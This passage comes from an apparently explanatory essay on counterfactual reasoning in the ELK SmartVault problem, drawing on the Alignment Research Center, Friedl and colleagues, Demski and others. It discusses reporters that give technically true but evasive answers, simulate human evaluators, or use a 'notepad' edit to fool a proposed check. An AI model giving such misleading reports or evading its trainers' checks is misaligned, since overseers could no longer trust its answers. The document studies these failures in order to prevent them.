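The backtracking answer on the night of the theft can change to "no" even if the office keeps scheduling inspections on one night in five. It changes once spot checks take place on about a quarter of all nights, five times as many as in the original model.

With the original inspections, if the thief ignores the schedule, the probabilities are again 0.09 and 0.99. A scheduled inspection no longer keeps her away, so it does not matter whether we imagine the inspection as scheduled or unannounced. An unreliable friend in the office would have a similar effect. If the friend warned her about only a random half of the scheduled inspections, the probability on the night of the theft would be 0.46, and the reporter would answer "no".

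A real monitoring system shows how much the strength of the response matters. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied US sites that measure particulate air pollution one day in six, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes before the year begins. Using satellite data from 2001 to 2013, Zou found 1.6 per cent less particulate pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The difference did not appear around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when a site stopped monitoring. Local governments were 10 per cent more likely to issue public air-quality warnings on monitored days, so they may have helped coordinate the reductions.

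This example meets the first two conditions, because the calendar is public and at least some polluters seem to respond to it. Suppose we ask what a monitor would have recorded on a day when it was off. If we backtrack, we change the calendar, polluters cut back a little, and the answer is slightly too low. But it still depends mostly on how dirty the air actually was, so it isn't evasive. The thief responds completely to the schedule, whereas polluters in Zou's data respond only a little on average. Their response was over 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. A backtracking answer would therefore be least accurate when a county was close to the limit, which is when the regulator most needs accuracy.

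The remaining condition is that the answer may change the schedule. If we forbid this, an imagined inspection can only be a spot check, and the probabilities are again 0.09 and 0.99. However, we then have to decide which background variables to protect. A weaker measure, as we saw with the owner's impulse, is to make the schedule harder to change than the other variables. In this model, the reporter answers "no" on the night of the theft if the schedule keeps its actual value with probability at least 0.98, while W and N keep theirs with probability 0.9.

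Raising s for all three variables together still does not help:

| s | Night of the theft | Night of the fever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 0.264 | 0.941 | 0.987 |
| 0.53 | 0.893 | 0.991 |
| 0.9 | 0.821 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 0.802 | 0.9998 |

As s approaches 1, the probability on the night of the theft falls toward 0.8 but never below it, because a scheduled inspection remains four times as likely as a spot check. Lucas and Kemp show that s can also stand for how recently the imagined world separated from the actual one, with values near 1 meaning very recently. But their kernel lets all the background variables start varying at the same moment, so even a very late separation can produce a scheduled inspection. Moving Schwarz's fork time to just before midnight is different, because by then it is too late for anyone to be forewarned by seeing the schedule.

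The 0.9 figure is also higher than the values that best describe how people reason. Lucas and Kemp fit their own experiments best with s = 0.53. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another. The students then judged, for example, how likely a particular mouse would have been to have one hormone if researchers had observed that it lacked another. The median s was 0.264, but it varied widely between students. For about a fifth of them, the best-fitting model ignored the facts about the particular mouse, which amounts to setting s to 0.

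With s = 0, the owner would get the same probability, 0.983, on both nights, so even an exact number would not help him. We should be careful applying these results to the vault, since Rehder and colleagues asked only what would have followed from a different observation, not what would have happened if somebody had intervened. Still, if people's backtracking judgements are a guide, choosing s = 0.9 makes the backtracking answer look more informative than it would normally be.

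### Lies, refusals and simulated humans

Many other reporters would also leave the owner with 0.469 bits of uncertainty, including one that denied every theft and one that always refused to answer. But a reporter that always said the opposite of the truth would remove all his uncertainty, if he knew it did this. The number of bits measures how well the answers track what happened, so we can't use it to tell whether an answer is a lie.

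Friedl and colleagues distinguish an honest answer, which reports what the agent thinks most probable, from a truthful one, which is correct. We can use this distinction to separate the backtracking answer from a lie. Both definitions assume that it is clear which variable the question is about, but the owner's question could be about what an inspector finds either on a night with the schedule left blank or on a night when the schedule may differ. If it is about the second, "the diamond" is the honest answer on both nights.

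Whether the backtracking answer is also true depends on how strongly the reporter words it. In the model without spot checks, the imagined inspector always finds the diamond, so "you would have found it" is true on the backtracking reading. With spot checks, he finds it with probability 0.821 on the night of the theft, so a careful reporter should say only that the owner would very probably have found it. This is more accurate, but the reporter could still give the same answer on both nights.

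A refusal differs because it leaves the owner aware of what he does not know. If the reporter says on both nights that it cannot answer, he still believes there is a 10 per cent chance of a theft. The refusal has to be the same on both nights, though, because a reporter that refused only after thefts would reveal every theft.

The human simulator of Christiano and colleagues is harder to distinguish from the backtracking reporter, because both answer that the diamond would be there on the two nights we have considered. They would differ if the thief forgot to tamper with the camera and the video showed her taking the diamond. Someone who watched the theft and took the question in the ordinary sense would say that the pedestal would have been empty, so the human simulator gives the same answer. The backtracking reporter still answers "you would have found the diamond", since a scheduled inspection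 would have kept the thief at home even if she forgot the camera. Unlike the human simulator, which fails when the visible evidence is misleading, the backtracking reporter can fail even when the owner has seen the theft.

### Why a true answer can still mislead

An owner who understood that the reporter was backtracking would ignore its "yes" and still put the chance of a theft at 10 per cent. An owner who takes the answer as evidence about last night will lower that estimate to zero, even though he has learned nothing about whether there was a theft. He will be wrong on one uninspected night in ten.

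This can cost him money. Suppose checking in the morning costs him $100, and discovering a theft early enough to recover the diamond is worth $5,000. With a 10 per cent chance of a theft, checking is worth $500 on average, so he should do it. Once the reporter has reassured him, he sees no reason to check, so he does worse than if the reporter had refused to answer.

He makes this mistake because he expects a relevant answer. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation assume others are cooperating, which includes saying things that bear on the subject. The owner asked because he wanted to know about his diamond, so he assumes the answer is about it.

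Experiments on politicians' evasions suggest that listeners can easily fail to notice when a speaker answers the wrong question. Rogers and Norton, in *The Artful Dodger*, showed 333 people a four-minute mock debate. One speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, but some listeners heard the moderator ask him about health care and others heard the moderator ask him about illegal drugs. Afterwards, the listeners chose from four options which question he had been asked. Of those who heard the health care question, 85 per cent chose correctly, compared with only 45 per cent of those who heard the drugs question. Another 40 per cent of the drugs group thought he had been asked about health care.

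How well listeners remembered the question depended heavily on what they were paying attention to. Among those who heard the question about drugs, 39 per cent remembered it correctly when they had no particular instructions, 25 per cent when they were judging how much they liked the speakers, and 69 per cent when they were watching for whether the speakers answered their questions. The answer itself was not hard to classify, since 94 per cent of 48 other people who read it on its own matched it to the question about health care.

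The owner has some advantages over these listeners, since he asked the question himself and has a diamond at stake. But his task is harder in one way, because the backtracking answer fits the wording of his question perfectly. In a later experiment, Rogers and Norton found that people noticed evasions more often if the question stayed on the screen during the answer, but seeing his question again would not help the owner much. To notice the problem, he would have to think of a second reading of the question and ask the reporter which reading it had used.

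### Does he learn something about deterrence?

Somebody might object that the backtracking answer is informative. On the night of the theft, it is "yes" only because the thief checks the schedule. The owner could learn from the "yes" that scheduled inspections deter the thief, which is useful to anyone guarding a vault.

We have not yet tested this objection fairly, because we assumed that the owner already knew how a would-be thief behaves. Suppose instead that he thinks it equally likely that would-be thieves check the schedule and that they ignore it. The reporter knows which is true and holds that fact fixed when it backtracks. It now answers "no" only if there was a would-be thief last night and she ignores schedules, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Otherwise it answers "yes".

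After a "yes", the probability that thieves check the schedule rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. On average, a yes or no removes only 0.05 bits of the owner's one bit of uncertainty about whether they check it. The owner learns so little because nobody wants to rob the vault on nine nights out of ten, and on those nights the answer is "yes" whether or not thieves check the schedule.

He now learns more about the diamond than about deterrence. A "no" means the diamond was certainly stolen, and a "yes" lowers the probability of theft from 10 per cent to 0.05/0.95, or about 5 per cent. On average, the answer removes 0.19 of his 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the theft. So an answer that was completely evasive can become somewhat informative when the asker knows less about the thief. But the thefts that a "yes" still conceals are all by thieves who plan around inspections, and those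 are the ones the owner most needs help to detect.

The reporter could tell him much more about deterrence by adding an explanation, such as "because the thief would have seen the schedule and stayed at home". This would answer his question about her habits but not the one about the diamond, because the same explanation is also true on the night of the fever.

If he wants to know about deterrence, he can ask how many thefts there would be if the office scheduled an inspection every night. In the original model, there are thefts on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent of nights, and on none if the office schedules an inspection every night. This helps him decide how many inspections to pay for. The calculation uses the thief's general habits but not what happened last night, so he can't use it to decide whether to call the police this morning.

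Zou could answer both kinds of question about air pollution because the satellite measured the air on both monitored and unmonitored days. The difference between them shows how much polluters respond to the monitoring schedule, which helps a regulator decide how often to monitor. But someone with asthma who wants to know what the air was like on an unmonitored day needs the satellite's measurement for that day, not the information that the air would have been cleaner if monitoring had been scheduled.

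## Would a trained predictor backtrack, and could training prevent it?

So far we have chosen the kernel ourselves, but nobody chooses one for a predictor that learns from recordings, so whether it backtracks depends on what it has learned and how we query it. The simplest query is to specify that an inspection took place and see what the predictor predicts is on the pedestal.

### Conditioning on an inspection

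In the vault model, with scheduled inspections on one night in five and spot checks on one in twenty, the schedule keeps a would-be thief at home on 200 of 1,000 nights. She comes on the other 800, and 40 of those have a spot check. The inspector therefore finds an empty pedestal on 40 of the 240 inspected nights, or about 17 per cent. She steals on all 760 nights without an inspection.

Suppose a predictor has learned these frequencies and is sure there was a would-be thief last night. If we tell it there was also an inspection, it will predict that the diamond is safe. This is conditioning, which means keeping only the possibilities that fit the new information and rescaling their probabilities. The prediction is correct for inspected nights, but the inspector does nothing to protect the diamond. If we could put him in the vault at midnight on all 1,000 nights without changing the schedule,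 he would find an empty pedestal on 800 of them.

The two figures differ because the schedule causes both the inspection and the thief's absence. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of the general point. When two variables are linked only by a common cause, forcing a value on one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Observing that value changes the probabilities of the cause, and through them those of the other variable.

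Models that act on their own predictions can make the same mistake, as *Shaking the foundations* (2021) explains. Suppose a model learns from the notes of doctors who had seen test results that the notes leave out. The model writes "prescribe antibiotics", reads this back like any other line in the notes, and infers that the test found an infection. To prevent this, we have to treat the model's own line as an intervention, so that it counts as evidence about what comes after it but not about what came before. Unlike conditioning, this requires us to know the causal structure.

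Conditioning and intervening give the same result if the model can observe everything relevant. In the vault example, observing the schedule is enough. A predictor that is certain the schedule was blank can only explain an inspection as a spot check, which is no evidence about the thief, so it will expect an empty pedestal whenever there was a would-be thief.

For the night the owner asks about, however, the predictor's information may also include the fact that there was no spot check. The condition "an inspection took place" then contradicts that information and has probability zero, so the formula for conditioning would divide by zero. A neural network will still produce an answer, but the rules of probability no longer determine what that answer should be.

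In practice, a predictor is rarely certain. Suppose the records of scheduled inspections and of spot checks are each wrong one time in a hundred, and both show nothing for last night. If we then assume there was an inspection, at least one record must be wrong. Scheduled inspections are more common than spot checks, so the scheduled-inspection record is more likely to be the wrong one, and the probability of a theft is again about 17 per cent.

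Evidence of the theft itself can outweigh this. If the predictor has picked up a trace in the data that is a thousand times as likely after a theft as after a quiet night, the probability of a theft rises from 17 to more than 99 per cent. So conditioning is most likely to give an evasive answer when the predictor knows about the causes of a theft but has no traces of it. The SmartVault predictor is usually in this position, because it has to forecast what will happen before the vault carries out a plan.

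### Sensors that nobody built

A different problem arises if the predictor can tell that the inspection never happened. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center analysed this problem for a proposal to choose sensors at random, install them, and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. People could then ask the model for the readings of many sensors they had never installed, which would give them a better chance of noticing tampering.

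During training, every description refers to a real sensor. A model that can work out which sensors exist will recognise a description of one that doesn't. It may then predict what would follow in the dataset given that somebody had typed in this description. Since the sensor doesn't exist, the description is a sign that "something funny is going on", and what follows need not look like a sensor reading. Christiano thinks this may well be the most natural behaviour for a model that understands the world well. To give the intended answer, the model would have to reason about a physically impossible situation, which it never had to do in training. He adds that it would also be bad if the model assumed the sensor existed despite strong evidence against it, because its predictions might then be extremely strange.

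Suppose the owner gives his predictor a form headed "Inspector's report, midnight" for a night without an inspection. The predictor might predict that the form stays blank, or that a clerk filed it under the wrong date. Neither answer backtracks about the thief, but both are useless because they explain how the words came to be there when the predictor should be describing the room.

The contestant who proposed this strategy, a prizewinner in the Center's contest for such ideas, replied that the description could include the sensor's construction. A separate AI would write step-by-step instructions for building the sensor, and the state of the world given to the predictor would include those instructions being carried out. People could test the design elsewhere to check that it measured what it was supposed to. The contestant also suggested combining a sensor with a disturbance, such as a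 bystander who walks into the diamond room while a camera records what happens to them.

This deals with the impossible sensor, because the predictor now has a complete explanation of where the sensor came from. But that explanation has to begin before the reading. If workmen start installing a camera at nine, the thief may see them at ten and turn back. That would be a real effect of the installation, so even an interventional answer would describe a different evening from the one the owner asked about. The bystander is more promising, since walking into a room takes only a few seconds. But the predictor has presumably learned that people who walk into guarded vaults at midnight usually have an appointment. Unless its training data include visits without one, it may infer that there was an appointment and that the thief therefore stayed at home.

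The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar difficulty with better evaluators. One family of proposals trains a model on the judgements of numbered, increasingly careful evaluators, then asks for the judgement of an evaluator with a much higher number. The model may instead output whatever the data-generating process would produce given that number. It would then behave badly for numbers that the process could never generate, or would generate only by accident. Harris and colleagues also used a description that their model had not seen in training, and got better results than this argument would suggest. But their description only made the evaluator less suggestible, which is a much smaller step than describing a visit that the model knows never took place.

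### Editing the predictor instead

We could change the predictor's prediction by hand instead of telling it that there was an inspection. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) does this using a "do-wrapper". The model first predicts the next moment as if nobody had acted. The wrapper then overwrites the variables that the action sets, and the model continues from there without inferring why somebody acted. In the environments the paper studies, this treats actions correctly with any model, and the user only has to know which variables an action sets.

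To apply the do-wrapper to the vault, we would run the predictor to midnight without an inspection, put the owner in the doorway, and let the predictor continue. But the wrapper works on predicted observations, and the only observation here is the camera's picture. After the theft the camera plays an old recording, so adding the owner to the picture produces a video of him looking at a diamond that is no longer there. To find out what he would see in the room, we would have to add him to the predictor's representation of the room itself, and we don't know what form that representation takes.

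Abram Demski, who wrote *ELK Thought Dump*, proposed leaving this to the reporter. His reporter has to do more than answer questions. When somebody specifies a change, it must also modify the predictor so that the predictor reasons as if the change had happened. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in its contest, and this was the only prizewinner in its category. As the Center describes it, the procedure has five steps:

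1. Take a scene and let a human question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a change, in the form "What if the answer to question Q had been A?"
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter answer A.
4. Recompute everything that comes later in the predictor's computation.
5. Ask the reporter other questions, and let the human judge whether the answers are plausible.

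The reporter isn't told which change the human asked for and has to answer each question separately, using the predictor's state. This is meant to catch the human simulator. Suppose the human asks for a scene in which somebody has stolen the diamond but the video looks the same as before. A reporter that goes by the video will answer that the diamond is still there, and the human will know this is wrong because they specified the theft.

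Demski found a counterexample to this himself. A bad reporter can use a fixed part of the predictor as a notepad, where it writes down any change somebody asks for. To answer questions, it reads the note and works out what a human who knew about the change would say. The Center gives the same counterexample and adds that a note can be a much smaller edit than a real change to the scene, so a search for the smallest edit will select the note. Demski observes that such a reporter would look suspicious because it would always read the same place, whatever the question. He asks whether this pattern could be used to repair the proposal, but a reporter could also spread its notes over many places.

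The Center's other objection is that the predictor may contain nothing suitable to edit. The procedure works best if each answer depends on a few fixed variables. If the answer to "is there an inspector in the room?" depends on many activations, and on different ones in different scenes, it is hard to change that answer without changing the rest.

Step 4 raises a further problem. The interventional reading changes only what an inspection causes, while the procedure recomputes whatever comes later in the computation, and the two may differ. Demski points out elsewhere in the essay that a model that reasons about the world can reverse its causal order, for example when it infers the past from new observations. If the predictor infers what was on the schedule partly from whether an inspector came, it computes its belief about the schedule after its belief about the inspector. Adding an inspector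 would then also put an entry in the schedule and leave the thief at home. The reporter would have backtracked even though we had intervened on the predictor.

### Inspections chosen by dice

The predictor learned from its data to link inspections with absent thieves, so we could try to change the data. The link disappears if people choose inspections at random, for example by rolling a die, and independently of anything a thief can see. Would-be thieves and blank schedules would then be as common on inspected nights as on other nights, so conditioning on a random inspection would give the same answer as intervening.

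The spot checks in the vault model already work like this. A predictor given only the information that "there was an inspection" will assign most of the probability to a scheduled one. But if the records mark which inspections were spot checks, the predictor can learn that 80 per cent of would-be thieves succeed on nights with a spot check, the same rate as on nights without one.

That still leaves the night when the predictor knows there was no spot check. We can avoid this problem by asking the question before rolling the die. Every midnight, the owner asks the reporter what an inspector would find if he went in now. After the reporter answers, the owner rolls a die and sends an inspector in if the die shows a six. The inspector's finding is the correct answer for that night, and on other nights nobody marks the answer.

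The reporter gets the same question every night, so the question isn't evidence that something odd is going on. The reporter also can't behave differently on the nights its trainers check, because nobody has chosen those nights yet when it answers. If it always answered "you would find the diamond" because inspections are usually scheduled, it would be wrong on every night with a theft, and its trainers would catch it on one in six of those nights.

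*Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that language models struggle with counterfactual questions because their training data contain only what happened. Rolling a die to choose which nights to inspect doesn't remove that limit, since we never learn what an inspector would have found on a night when nobody went in. But the inspected nights are a random sample of all nights, so a reporter that does well on them should do equally well on the rest.

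Examples would be scarce. Thefts happen on 8 per cent of nights in the model, so the die would produce a marked theft about once every 75 nights, or five times a year. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives some reason to hope that a small number could be enough. It discusses models that, like the one that wrote its own prescription, draw false conclusions about hidden facts from actions. The paper recommends first training such a model on plentiful data that contain the misleading link, so that it can learn how the world works in general, and then removing the false inference with a smaller amount of data from the correct distribution. For the vault, this would mean years of ordinary recordings followed by a shorter period with the die.

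The scheme works only if neither the thief nor the reporter can see the result of the die. If the owner repeats his question the next morning, when the reporter can see from the records that nobody went in, he is again asking a kind of question that it never had to answer in training. He should keep the answer from midnight or hide those records from the reporter. Random inspections also cover only nights like the ones in the sample, which might not include a thief with a new method of tampering.

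### When the edit can be carried out

We can test some counterfactuals by making the antecedent true and seeing what happens, so we don't need a sample of similar cases. Suppose a language model gets a question wrong, and somebody says it would have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently. We can reword the question and run the model again.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this with a system called CHIVE. It takes 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then tries to explain each case with 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, runs the model again and measures how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because the parameter names misled it. If this explanation is right, renaming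 the parameters should prevent the error, and anybody can check whether it does.

The experiments also tested tools that read a model's internal activations. Karvonen and colleagues showed an AI agent a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and asked how probable it was that the claim was true. Some agents could also consult one of three such tools up to five times, but none of these agents did better than one that had only read the transcript. The tools' output often described both the behaviour and the prompt feature that supposedly caused it, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other. Reading a counterfactual answer straight from a predictor's internal state may therefore be difficult, because a tool that detects "inspection" and "thief at home" in the predictor doesn't thereby reveal whether the first would have led to the second.

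Training on the experiments' outcomes worked better. Two Qwen models learned to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. They also improved substantially at saying whether they would have answered differently without a hint in the prompt, a kind of question that was not in their training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses the same system to produce training data for another model. The data includes 1,753 edits that changed how often a behaviour occurred by either at least 50 percentage points or at most 10, so that the correct answer was clear.

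Backtracking isn't a problem here because nothing inside the model causes the prompt. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) explains that this is why we can compute counterfactual outputs in the same way as factual ones, by running the model on the changed prompt. People have reasons for the prompts they write, but an experimenter can change a word without changing those reasons. The owner can't rerun last night with an inspector present. In a simulated vault, he could save the state of the world at midnight, rerun the night with an inspector added, and grade the reporter's answer. But the Alignment Research Center doubts that people could build simulations realistic and varied enough for honesty learned in them to carry over to the real world.

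Even an edit we carry out may change more than we intended. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that we can't change only a patient's gender in a prompt, because we have to use particular words to do it, and the model may react to those words. An inspection ordered by a dice roll also changes more than whether an inspector is present, since the inspector switches on the lights and parks outside.

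### What tests of language models measure

Many reporters in the near future will probably be language models, so we would like to know which reading these models use when nobody specifies one. Most tests only count correct answers, and the total doesn't show how many of the errors came from backtracking.

The most useful design for our purposes is in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), which gives models pairs of problems based on the same code. In one problem a variable is hidden, and the model has to infer its value from the code's output on one input before it can work out what a different input would have produced. For example, a program might add a hidden number to its input and turn 3 into 10, and the model would have to say what it would have returned for 5. In the other problem the hidden value is given, so the model only has to run the code with the new input.

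Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect when they knew the hidden value but scored less than half when they had to infer it. On problems with a certain kind of loop, other models mostly scored below 10 per cent when the value was hidden, although they could score above 70 per cent when it was given. These models date from 2025 and much stronger ones exist now, so the kind of mistake matters more than the scores. The models often failed at the first step of Pearl's procedure, inferring the background, though they could replace an equation and run the rest. A reporter with this weakness could read the owner's question in the right sense and still answer evasively, because if it doesn't carry over what it knows about last night, it will give the same answer after the theft as after the fever.

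*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) tests language models on 25 puzzles from the philosophy of causation, written out as rules such as "If C would occur at t1, D would occur at t2." The models had to say whether the last event occurs and what caused it. GPT-3.5 identified the causes correctly in one puzzle and GPT-4 in 13.

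One puzzle happens to separate the two readings. Event C causes both B and D. B would cause F, which would prevent E, but D stops B from causing F, so E occurs. Was D a cause of E? On the interventional reading, we remove D and leave everything else alone. B then causes F and E doesn't occur, so D was a cause. If we backtrack, D would have been missing only because C was missing. B would then have been missing too, and E would have occurred anyway, so D makes no difference. Vervoort and Nikolaev count D as a cause. GPT-4 correctly explained that D had prevented F, but then mistakenly concluded that E could not occur without F, so it got the puzzle wrong for a reason other than backtracking.

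A few sentences of advice can change such scores a lot. In *FLEx*, Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026) collected between 4 and 11 human explanations of a model's typical errors, condensed them into a short text and put it before every new question. On CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions, this raised one Gemma model's score from 68.7 to 84.9 per cent, and the average gain over 11 models was 8.7 percentage points. If instructions work as well for the choice between readings, telling the reporter to hold the schedule fixed might prevent much of the backtracking without retraining.

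A direct test would be easy to build. We could describe the vault to a model in words, including everything that happened on the night of the theft, and ask what the owner would have found at midnight, then do the same for the night of the fever. If the model answers "the diamond" for both nights, it is backtracking or ignoring the facts, and we could tell which by also asking whether the thief came. To measure the effect of a conversation, we could first ask how the inspection would have come about, as Gerstenberg and colleagues did with their machine.

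### What feedback alone can't settle

If a model fails such a test, we could reward interventional answers until it gives them reliably, but the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues limits what this can guarantee. As we saw, even perfect feedback may produce a reporter that simulates its evaluator. We need the proof and some further assumptions to work out what this implies for the choice between readings.

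Friedl and colleagues describe the world with a causal model that also contains the agent's answers and its score. Besides the earlier assumptions of shared variables and unambiguous questions, they assume that the agent makes no mistakes about what it directly observes. The developers choose the score, the training situations and the learning algorithm, but the score can depend only on what the developers can observe. Training may produce any agent whose answers are the best possible in all the training situations.

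The proof compares two ways of scoring an answer:

- Score 1 if the answer is what is most probably true.
- Score 1 if the answer is what the evaluator believes.

As long as the evaluator is right, the same answers earn full marks on both scores. An agent that aims for the second score in every situation does perfectly in training, so an indifferent method may produce it. In a situation outside training where the evaluator would be wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

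The theorem assumes that every question has only one meaning, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between readings. But its proof uses a more general lemma, which holds for any two scores that reward the same answers in training and very different ones elsewhere. We can therefore let one score reward interventional answers and the other reward backtracking answers. If both scores reward the same answers in every training situation, an indifferent method may produce a reporter that backtracks.

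Marks based on real inspections are in this position if the reporter can see whether an inspection took place. Somebody has to go into the vault to find out the correct answer. On nights when somebody does, the antecedent is true, so neither reading has to change anything, and both give the answer that the inspector found. The readings give different answers only on nights without an inspection, and those nights have no marks. Adding more inspected nights therefore can't make the marks favour one reading over the other. Rolling the die after the reporter has answered avoids this, because the reporter then has to answer without knowing whether there will be an inspection.

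The trainers could instead mark uninspected nights for which they know the whole story, perhaps because the thief forgot about the camera. Such nights separate the readings only if the markers always use the interventional one. Question order affected the participants in Gerstenberg's experiment, and it could affect markers too. Friedl and colleagues' result for evaluators who make learnable mistakes holds for almost all environments where the agent makes a single decision, the best answer varies with the circumstances, and the answer affects only the score. There, if markers backtrack whenever somebody has just mentioned the schedule, a perfectly trained reporter will learn to do so too.

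The theorem does not rule out methods like Demski's, which also test how a reporter arrives at its answers. Nor does it rule out better marking. Markers left to decide what an inspection would have changed will sometimes disagree, so they need a written rule about what to hold fixed.

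## Which rules would forbid backtracking about an inspection?

A rule that forbids backtracking has to specify what may differ from the actual night when we imagine an inspector in the vault at midnight. We can test candidate rules on the model with spot checks, in which the office schedules an inspection on one night in five, spot checks take place on one night in twenty, and the thief hears only about the scheduled inspections. A good rule should give a probability of 0 that the inspector finds the diamond on the night of the theft, and 1 on the night of the fever. Unrestricted backtracking gave 0.821 and 0.998.

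The rules also differ in how much their designer has to know. No rule can help a reporter that has no idea whether there was a would-be thief, so we assume the reporter knows this and ask what else the designer needs to know.

### Setting the inspection by hand

The simplest rule bans all backtracking. We set the inspection to 1 by intervention, as before. This leaves the schedule and any theft at ten unchanged and gives probabilities of 0 and 1.

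The designer needs to know what an inspection affects, but very little about what causes one. The rule deletes the equation I := S or N, so a designer who had misjudged the frequency of spot checks would still get the right answer.

The model must also have a variable that stands only for the inspector's presence. Suppose the records mark each night only as "inspection" or "no inspection", and the model built from them has a single variable J for both the schedule entry and the visit. The thief's equation is then T := W and not J. Intervening to set J to 1 also sets the thief's warning, so the thief stays at home and the inspector finds the diamond on both nights.

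### Fixing the past up to a chosen time

A time cut holds fixed everything settled before a chosen moment. Background variables not yet settled at that moment may change if the antecedent requires it, and all the equations still hold. Lewis and Jackson both fix the past in roughly this way, though they let a miracle bring about the antecedent. On Khoo's theory the moment depends on the conversation, whereas here the designer chooses it.

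To apply the rule, we must add times to the model. Suppose the office fixes the schedule at noon, the thief comes at ten, and a duty manager decides at eleven whether to order a spot check. If we cut at half past ten, the schedule is blank and any theft has already happened. Only a spot check can still bring an inspector to the vault, so the probabilities are 0 and 1. Without spot checks, nothing after half past ten could cause an inspection, and we would need one of Lewis's small miracles.

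If we cut at nine in the morning instead, both kinds of inspection are still possible. If the thief's health is already settled by then, Lucas and Kemp's kernel at s = 0.9 makes about 80 per cent of the imagined inspections scheduled ones, and the probabilities are 0.803 and 1. A cut at six in the evening does better, because the schedule is blank by then. But if the thief could still fall ill or recover before ten, the kernel can also change the thief's health, and we get 0.09 and 0.99, which is good enough for a yes-or-no answer.

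A designer who uses this rule needs to know when things happened, but not what caused what. The rule also suits a predictor that goes through the night's events in order, since it could stop at half past ten and continue from there.

We can't tell from the time of a decision whether the thief hears about it. Suppose the duty manager secretly decides on spot checks at 11 a.m., and the office still fixes the schedule at noon. If the cut is before eleven, both kinds of inspection are open, and the probability on the night of the theft is 0.803. If it is between eleven and noon, only a scheduled inspection is open, and the probability is 1 on both nights. After noon, neither is open. No cut gives the right answer, even though the thief knows nothing about spot checks.

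### Holding chosen variables fixed

We can choose particular facts to hold fixed instead of choosing a time. *Causality Without Causal Models* uses this method to define when one event causes another. Roughly, A caused B if there is some true fact C such that B would not have happened if A had not happened and C had still been true. The choice of C determines whether the past may change.

In the paper's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Normally, we would say Billy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter, because Suzy's rock would have shattered it anyway. But suppose a single background variable determines who throws, and the closest world where Billy doesn't throw is one where nobody does. The bottle is intact in that world, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. If C includes the actual value of the background variable, we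 can no longer backtrack, and Billy's throw stops counting as a cause. Fixing only some of the causes still allows some backtracking.

The owner can apply this method just by rewording his question to "What would I have found if I had inspected the vault at midnight, with the schedule as it actually was?" He doesn't need to know what was on the schedule. With this wording, the imagined inspection has to be a spot check. If we also keep the would-be thief as she was, the probabilities are 0 and 1.

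The same wording works if the office schedules every inspection. The backtracking procedure of von Kügelgen and colleagues gave no answer in that case because it never violates an equation. *Causality Without Causal Models* allows possible worlds in which an equation fails, so an inspector can turn up even though the schedule is blank. This approach requires someone to specify which possible worlds are closest to the actual one.

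Holding a fact fixed can make the answer more evasive than holding nothing fixed. For example, if the owner asks what he would have found "with no spot check, as on the actual night", the imagined inspection has to be a scheduled one, and both probabilities are then 1.

We can also hold fixed something between the schedule and the thief's decision. The paper describes a lender whose decisions depend on an applicant's gender in two ways, through salary and through perceived reliability. To isolate the effect through salary, we vary the gender but hold the perceived reliability at its actual value. In the vault, the schedule leads to an inspection directly, but it influences the theft only through what the friend tells the thief. If we hold fixed that she heard no inspection was planned, even a scheduled inspection doesn't keep her away, and the probabilities are 0 and 1. This rule requires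 the designer to know how the thief gets her information, and it fails if she has a second informant.

### Listing what may change

We can also do the reverse and list the background variables that may change, while all the others keep their actual values. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* calls this list the scope. Suppose the variables in the scope have actual values e and the others have actual values ē. The imagined background is then (e′, ē), and a kernel K(e′ | e, ē) gives the probability of each e′. The rest of the backtracking procedure stays the same.

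An antecedent is feasible under a scope if the permitted changes can make it true. With Lucas and Kemp's kernel at s = 0.9, the vault gives these probabilities of finding the diamond:

| Variables that may change | Night of the theft | Night of the fever |
|---|---|---|
| N (spot check) | 0 | 1 |
| S (schedule) | 1 | 1 |
| W (would-be thief) | Not feasible | Not feasible |
| N and W | 0.09 | 0.99 |
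| S and N | 0.803 | 1 |
| S, N and W | 0.821 | 0.998 |

If only N may change, the answer is the same as under intervention. If only S may change, the answer is completely evasive. Each case allows only one way to get an inspection, so every kernel that gives that way nonzero probability produces the same answer.

This is useful because we can't learn the kernel from records, which show how often inspections happen but not which imagined night belongs with which actual one. The paper illustrates the problem with a model that predicts from census data whether somebody earns more than $50,000. It considers people whose actual prediction is "no" and whose imagined one is "yes", and asks what share of them have at least a bachelor's degree in the imagined world. If we know only how common each result is in each world, that share could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent in 16 of the 18 settings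 examined. If we also know how many people go from "no" to "yes", the median range shrinks to about 12 percentage points.

The paper also proves that when one scope contains another, any antecedent feasible under the smaller scope is feasible under the larger one, provided that the larger scope's kernel still allows the added variables to keep their actual values. Without that condition, the result can fail. For example, an inspection on a night with a blank schedule is feasible if only N may change, but not if we add S and choose a kernel that always reverses the schedule's actual value.

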